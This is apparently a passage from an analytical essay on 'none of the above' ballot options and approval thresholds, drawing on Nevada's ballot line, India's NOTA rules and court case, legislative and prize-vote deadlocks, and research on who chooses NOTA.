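Under a majority-approval threshold, a candidate needs 51 approvals, so X fails with 40. Y's result depends on how many of X's supporters also approve of Y, which the vote totals do not show. If none do, Y has 25 approvals and nobody wins. If at least 26 do, Y passes the threshold and becomes mayor despite coming last in the plurality count.

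Adding "none" to the ballot still produces a single outcome, because "none" is an option that either wins or loses. An approval threshold gives an empty result whenever no candidate has enough approvals, even if voters agree on nothing else.

Much of this difference comes from giving each voter only one mark. If voters instead rank "none" between the candidates they accept and those they reject, like the status quo in the earlier example with two proposals, "none" beats X by 60 to 40. A candidate beats "none" exactly when more voters accept the candidate than reject them, which is the majority threshold again. If X's supporters also find Y unacceptable, "none" beats Y by 75 to 25, and any rule that elects Condorcet winners returns "none". X therefore wins mainly because of plurality counting, and a group that wants a single outcome could keep the "none" line and change how votes are counted.

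### When "none" comes first

The best-known real elections with a "none" line are Nevada's, where "none" cannot win. The state has offered "None of these candidates" in statewide races since 1976, according to CapRadio's *None option on Nevada ballots to stay* (2014). Under the law in Justia's *2025 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2025), officials must publish the number of "none" votes, but only votes for named candidates determine the winner. A voter who chooses "none" may not also mark a candidate. If X had 30 votes, Y 25 and "none" 45, X would still win.

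According to Gigafact (2022), "none" had by then come first several times in Nevada primaries but never in a general election. In February 2024 it received about twice as many votes as Nikki Haley, the leading named candidate in a Republican presidential primary that Donald Trump had not entered. Republicans had sued in 2012 to remove the option, fearing that it could sway close races, but the suit failed in 2013.

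India adopted a similar rule for a different reason. Ujhelyi, Chatterjee and Szabó (2020), in *None Of The Above*, explain that voters could hand in a blank paper ballot, but electronic voting machines made this impossible. Anyone who wanted to reject every candidate then had to tell the clerk, who wrote it down next to the voter's thumbprint. In September 2013 the Supreme Court ordered a "None of the Above" (NOTA) option so that voters could reject every candidate in secret.

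In India, NOTA votes do not affect who wins. According to the Election Commission of India's *Supreme Court's judgement for "None of the Above" option on EVM* (2013), the candidate with the most valid votes takes the seat even if more people choose NOTA. NOTA votes also do not affect whether losing candidates forfeit their deposits. A losing candidate needs more than a sixth of the valid votes to keep the deposit, and the Commission's *Clarification on 'None of the above'* (2013) excludes NOTA votes from that total.

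NOTA's share of the vote in India's national elections is small and has fallen slightly. It was 1.08% in 2014, according to The Week's *2024 LS poll NOTA records lowest percentage share since introduced in 2014* (2025). The Election Commission of India's *Atlas 2024* (2025) gives 1.06% for 2019 and 0.99% (6,371,839 votes) for 2024.

The city of Indore was an exception in 2024. NDTV reported that Congress urged its supporters there to press NOTA after the party's candidate joined the rival BJP. Indore recorded 218,674 NOTA votes, more than four times as many as any other constituency (Deccan Herald, 2024), but this was only 14% of the vote (Factly's *Data*, 2024). This suggests that voters use the option much more when a party organises them and they have no candidate of their own.

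PMF IAS, a publisher of exam guides, reports that Maharashtra, Haryana, Puducherry, Delhi and Chandigarh treat NOTA as a "fictional electoral candidate" in Indian local elections and hold a new vote if it beats every real candidate. In the mayoral example, with 40, 25 and 35 votes, X would still win under this rule because "none" came second.

### A single candidate against nobody

When a parliamentary or state assembly seat in India has only one candidate, that candidate wins without a vote under section 53(2) of the country's election law, so voters cannot choose NOTA. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank in New Delhi, has asked the Supreme Court to change this. The petitioners want an election to be held even with one candidate, and cancelled if the candidate gets fewer votes than NOTA, according to LiveLaw's *Some Compulsory Mechanism Needed To Make People Vote, Says Supreme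 Court* (2026). Their lawyers argued that rivals often withdraw because of threats.

In April 2025 Justice Surya Kant asked the government whether a sole candidate might instead have to win at least 10% or 15% of the votes, The Wire reported. This would be far easier to pass than the petitioners' test. Under a 15% threshold, a sole candidate with 20 votes would win the seat even if 80 voters chose NOTA.

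At the hearing of February 2026, Kant, by then Chief Justice, remarked that if a candidate wins with 35% of the votes, 65% of people are voting against that candidate. This is true of X in the example by assumption, but it does not follow from ordinary votes, because someone who votes for Y may also find X acceptable. Ujhelyi and colleagues report that the winner of a typical Indian state seat gets about 45% of the vote, so a threshold of one half would leave many seats empty if every vote for a rival counted as a rejection. A threshold makes sense only if voters can mark on the ballot which candidates they accept.

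The court adjourned the case without deciding it. The Attorney General, R. Venkataramani, objected that changes to election law are for Parliament to make.

### Thresholds that chose nobody

When the baseball writers who vote on Hall of Fame membership elected no one in 2021, it did little harm because the Hall had no work that needed a new member, and most of the players could stand again. Andruw Jones received about a third of the votes that year and passed the threshold in 2026. His playing career had ended long before, so the repeated votes changed the voters' judgment without producing a better candidate.

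A prize vote can also end without a winner. In 2012, none of the three finalists for the Pulitzer Prize for fiction won a majority of the prize board's votes, so the board gave no award. In 2023, it gave the same prize to two novels. A year without an award disappoints novelists and booksellers, but readers can still buy the books.

An empty result disrupts the United States House of Representatives more, because the House cannot do its normal work without a Speaker. A candidate wins only with a majority of the votes cast for named people. In January 2023 fourteen ballots failed before Kevin McCarthy won on the fifteenth, and the House could not swear in its members until then. After it removed McCarthy that October, the House did almost no legislative work for three weeks while the Republicans nominated four people in turn. The last, Mike Johnson, won. The majority requirement did bring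 new candidates forward, although members would disagree about whether the fourth nominee was better than the first.

These three bodies use similar rules but would have very different reasons for changing them. The Hall could raise its threshold and elect no one in more years without much harm, but each failed ballot for Speaker stops a chamber's work.

### Who chooses "none"

Vote totals alone cannot show whether someone who voted "none" would otherwise have stayed at home or reluctantly picked a candidate. In Nevada's 2012 Senate race, the Republican Dean Heller beat the Democrat Shelley Berkley by about 12,000 votes, while more than 45,000 voters chose "none". These figures do not establish CapRadio's claim that the option played a role in determining the outcome. Even if everyone who chose "none" had instead picked one of the two, Berkley would have needed about 63% of them to win.

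Ujhelyi and colleagues studied what people who voted for "none of the above" (NOTA) in India would otherwise have done. Indian states hold their assembly elections at different times, so some voted with NOTA soon after September 2013, while others had recently voted without it. They compared how turnout changed in the two groups. Using 6,685 constituency results from 25 states between 2006 and 2014, they estimated that NOTA raised turnout by about 3 percentage points. When they instead followed the same constituencies over time, using data from only five states, the estimate was 1.2 points and too imprecise to rule out no effect.

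They then built a model in which each voter picks the option they like most from the candidates, NOTA and staying at home. They fitted it to vote totals and census data from 723 constituencies, allowing preferences to vary with literacy, minority status and rural work. Finally, they removed NOTA from the model to estimate what the voters who had chosen it would do instead.

| What they measured | Result |
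|---|---|
| Average NOTA share of the vote | 1.5%, and never above 11% |
| NOTA voters who would otherwise abstain | about two thirds |
| Constituencies where NOTA exceeded the winning margin | 97 of 1,176 |
| Elections in which protest voting changed the winner | under 0.5% |

The last two rows show that comparing NOTA's votes with the winning margin can be misleading. NOTA's votes exceeded the margin in about 8% of contests, but NOTA almost never changed the winner, because without it most of its supporters would not have voted and the rest would have split their votes among several candidates.

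Confusion was probably not the main reason voters pressed NOTA, though some may have pressed it by mistake. In the 2014 national election, NOTA received a larger share of the vote in states that had already used it (1.28%) than in the others (1.09%). If confusion had been the main cause, experience should have reduced the share. The increase in turnout also suggests that people came to the polls to use the option.

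A rejection of every candidate is not always evidence that the candidates are poor. NOTA did better in constituencies where the law reserves candidacy for members of historically disadvantaged castes or tribes. Ujhelyi and colleagues link this to voters who feel disenfranchised, but some of those voters may have refused to accept any candidate from these groups.

NOTA also received a larger share of the vote in constituencies with more illiterate voters, but the model estimates that illiterate voters themselves were less likely to choose it. Because ballots are secret, researchers have to infer individual choices from vote totals, and the result depends on the model they use. This model assumes that people vote for their favorite option regardless of its chance of winning. It also keeps the candidates the same when it removes NOTA, so it cannot show whether parties would nominate different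 people without it.

Ujhelyi and colleagues calculate that if voting were compulsory, a quarter of those who now abstain would choose NOTA. Compulsory voting would change the winner in 50% more constituencies without NOTA on the ballot than with it. A powerless "none" option can therefore still be useful, because it lets reluctant voters comply with the law without picking a candidate at random.

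### Comparing candidates with a vacancy

Roy reports in *Has NOTA improved quality of leaders?* that the judges at the February 2026 hearing objected that NOTA is not a person and cannot fill a seat, so letting it defeat a sole candidate could leave the seat empty. This is a good practical objection, and it applies equally to a threshold that rejects everyone. A district without a member has nobody to vote on its behalf, and a town without a mayor may have to delay its budget.

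But a forced choice also has drawbacks. If the town elects X, the 60 voters who find X unacceptable may have to live with the result for four years, whereas a vacancy might last three months. Supporters of a right to reject everyone can reply that a vacancy is also an outcome, so voters should compare it with the candidates. When the law fills the seat with whoever leads the count, it makes that comparison for voters, in effect ranking every possible winner above a vacancy.

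This reply seems right, but it changes what voters should be asked. Someone can think X unacceptable and still prefer X to an empty office. Suppose 15 of Y's 25 supporters hold this view. The 40 people who voted for X would also rather have X than nobody, so X beats the vacancy by 55 to 45, despite failing the majority-approval threshold. Whether the town should elect X depends on whether it wanted to know if X met a standard or if X was better than an empty office.

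Voters can answer the second question only if they know what will happen if nobody wins. The outgoing mayor might stay on, an official might take over as a caretaker, or the powers of the office might go unused. Someone who would accept a caretaker for three months might vote for X to avoid another year of the current mayor.

If the outgoing mayor stays in office until someone wins, her supporters also have an incentive to block every candidate. They can vote "none" to keep her in office without putting her on the ballot, and some of the 35 "none" votes might have been cast for this reason. The town could discourage the tactic by appointing a caretaker with limited powers and barring the outgoing mayor from the role. The same problem arises with laws and budgets, where rejecting every proposal normally preserves the status quo, but appointing a caretaker can't solve it there.

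Holding another election limits how long the vacancy lasts, but it costs money and requires voters to turn out again. If X and Y stand again and all 100 voters keep their opinions, the result will also be the same. The town could bar both candidates from the repeat, which would force parties to find new ones but would also exclude Y for a failure that may have been X's fault. Under Condorcet's procedure of 1788, voters instead add names to their lists until somebody has a majority. This costs less than a new campaign, though a candidate may eventually win only because tired voters have lowered their standards.

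A voter can weigh these drawbacks with a simple calculation. Suppose she thinks a repeat vote has a one-in-four chance of producing a mayor she values 20 points more than X, and will otherwise return X. Her expected gain is 5 points, so she should want another election only if she puts the harm from the delay below 5 points. Delaying a prize does almost no harm, so even a small chance of a better winner is worth waiting for, but delaying the choice of a Speaker may do more harm than any likely improvement would make up for. The repeats also have to stop at some point, and a town that elects the leading candidate after a second failure has again decided that any mayor is better than none.

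### Do repeat votes bring better candidates?

Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked at the same hearing whether NOTA had improved the quality of India's elected leaders. We can learn little about repeat votes from the national rule, because it never leads to one. Ujhelyi and colleagues found no evidence that NOTA changed the number of viable candidates or the closeness of elections, but parties had little reason to respond to votes without consequences. The petitioners' lawyers told the court that more people would use the option if it could affect the result.

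Even a binding NOTA might rarely lead to a repeat election. Its highest share in the 1,176 constituencies was 11%, which would almost never be enough to come first. Voters might choose it more often if it were binding, but nobody can tell how much more often until the rule changes.

Anyone studying the question would have to define in advance what makes a candidate better. Criminal records are an obvious measure, but Ujhelyi and colleagues estimate that Indian voters, on average, preferred candidates with a criminal history, especially one involving serious charges. They cite the political scientist Milan Vaishnav, who argues that voters see such a record as a sign that the candidate will do whatever it takes to protect supporters. A repeat vote might therefore produce a winner whom voters prefer but who has a worse criminal record. Using approval ballots in both votes would at least show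 whether voters considered the new winner more acceptable.

Comparing the first set of candidates with the second would exaggerate the benefit, because voters reject everyone only when the field is unusually poor. An ordinary field would look like an improvement even if the parties had learned nothing from the rejection. A fairer test would compare contests in which "none" narrowly came first with those in which it narrowly came second, in places with a binding rule, such as the Indian local elections. The two groups should be similar except that only the first held a repeat election. Researchers could compare how many voters approved of the eventual winners and how those winners performed in office, and weigh any improvement against the delay and the expense of a second vote.

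That comparison would miss any benefit from the threat alone. Parties might choose better candidates to avoid a repeat, and the rule could then work well without ever producing one. To detect this, researchers would need to compare candidates before and after the rule took effect, and with candidates in places that had not adopted it, much as Ujhelyi and colleagues did for turnout. However, the *Indian elections project*, which includes their study, finds that parties weigh several things besides voter support when they choose candidates, so the risk of a rejection might not change their choice.
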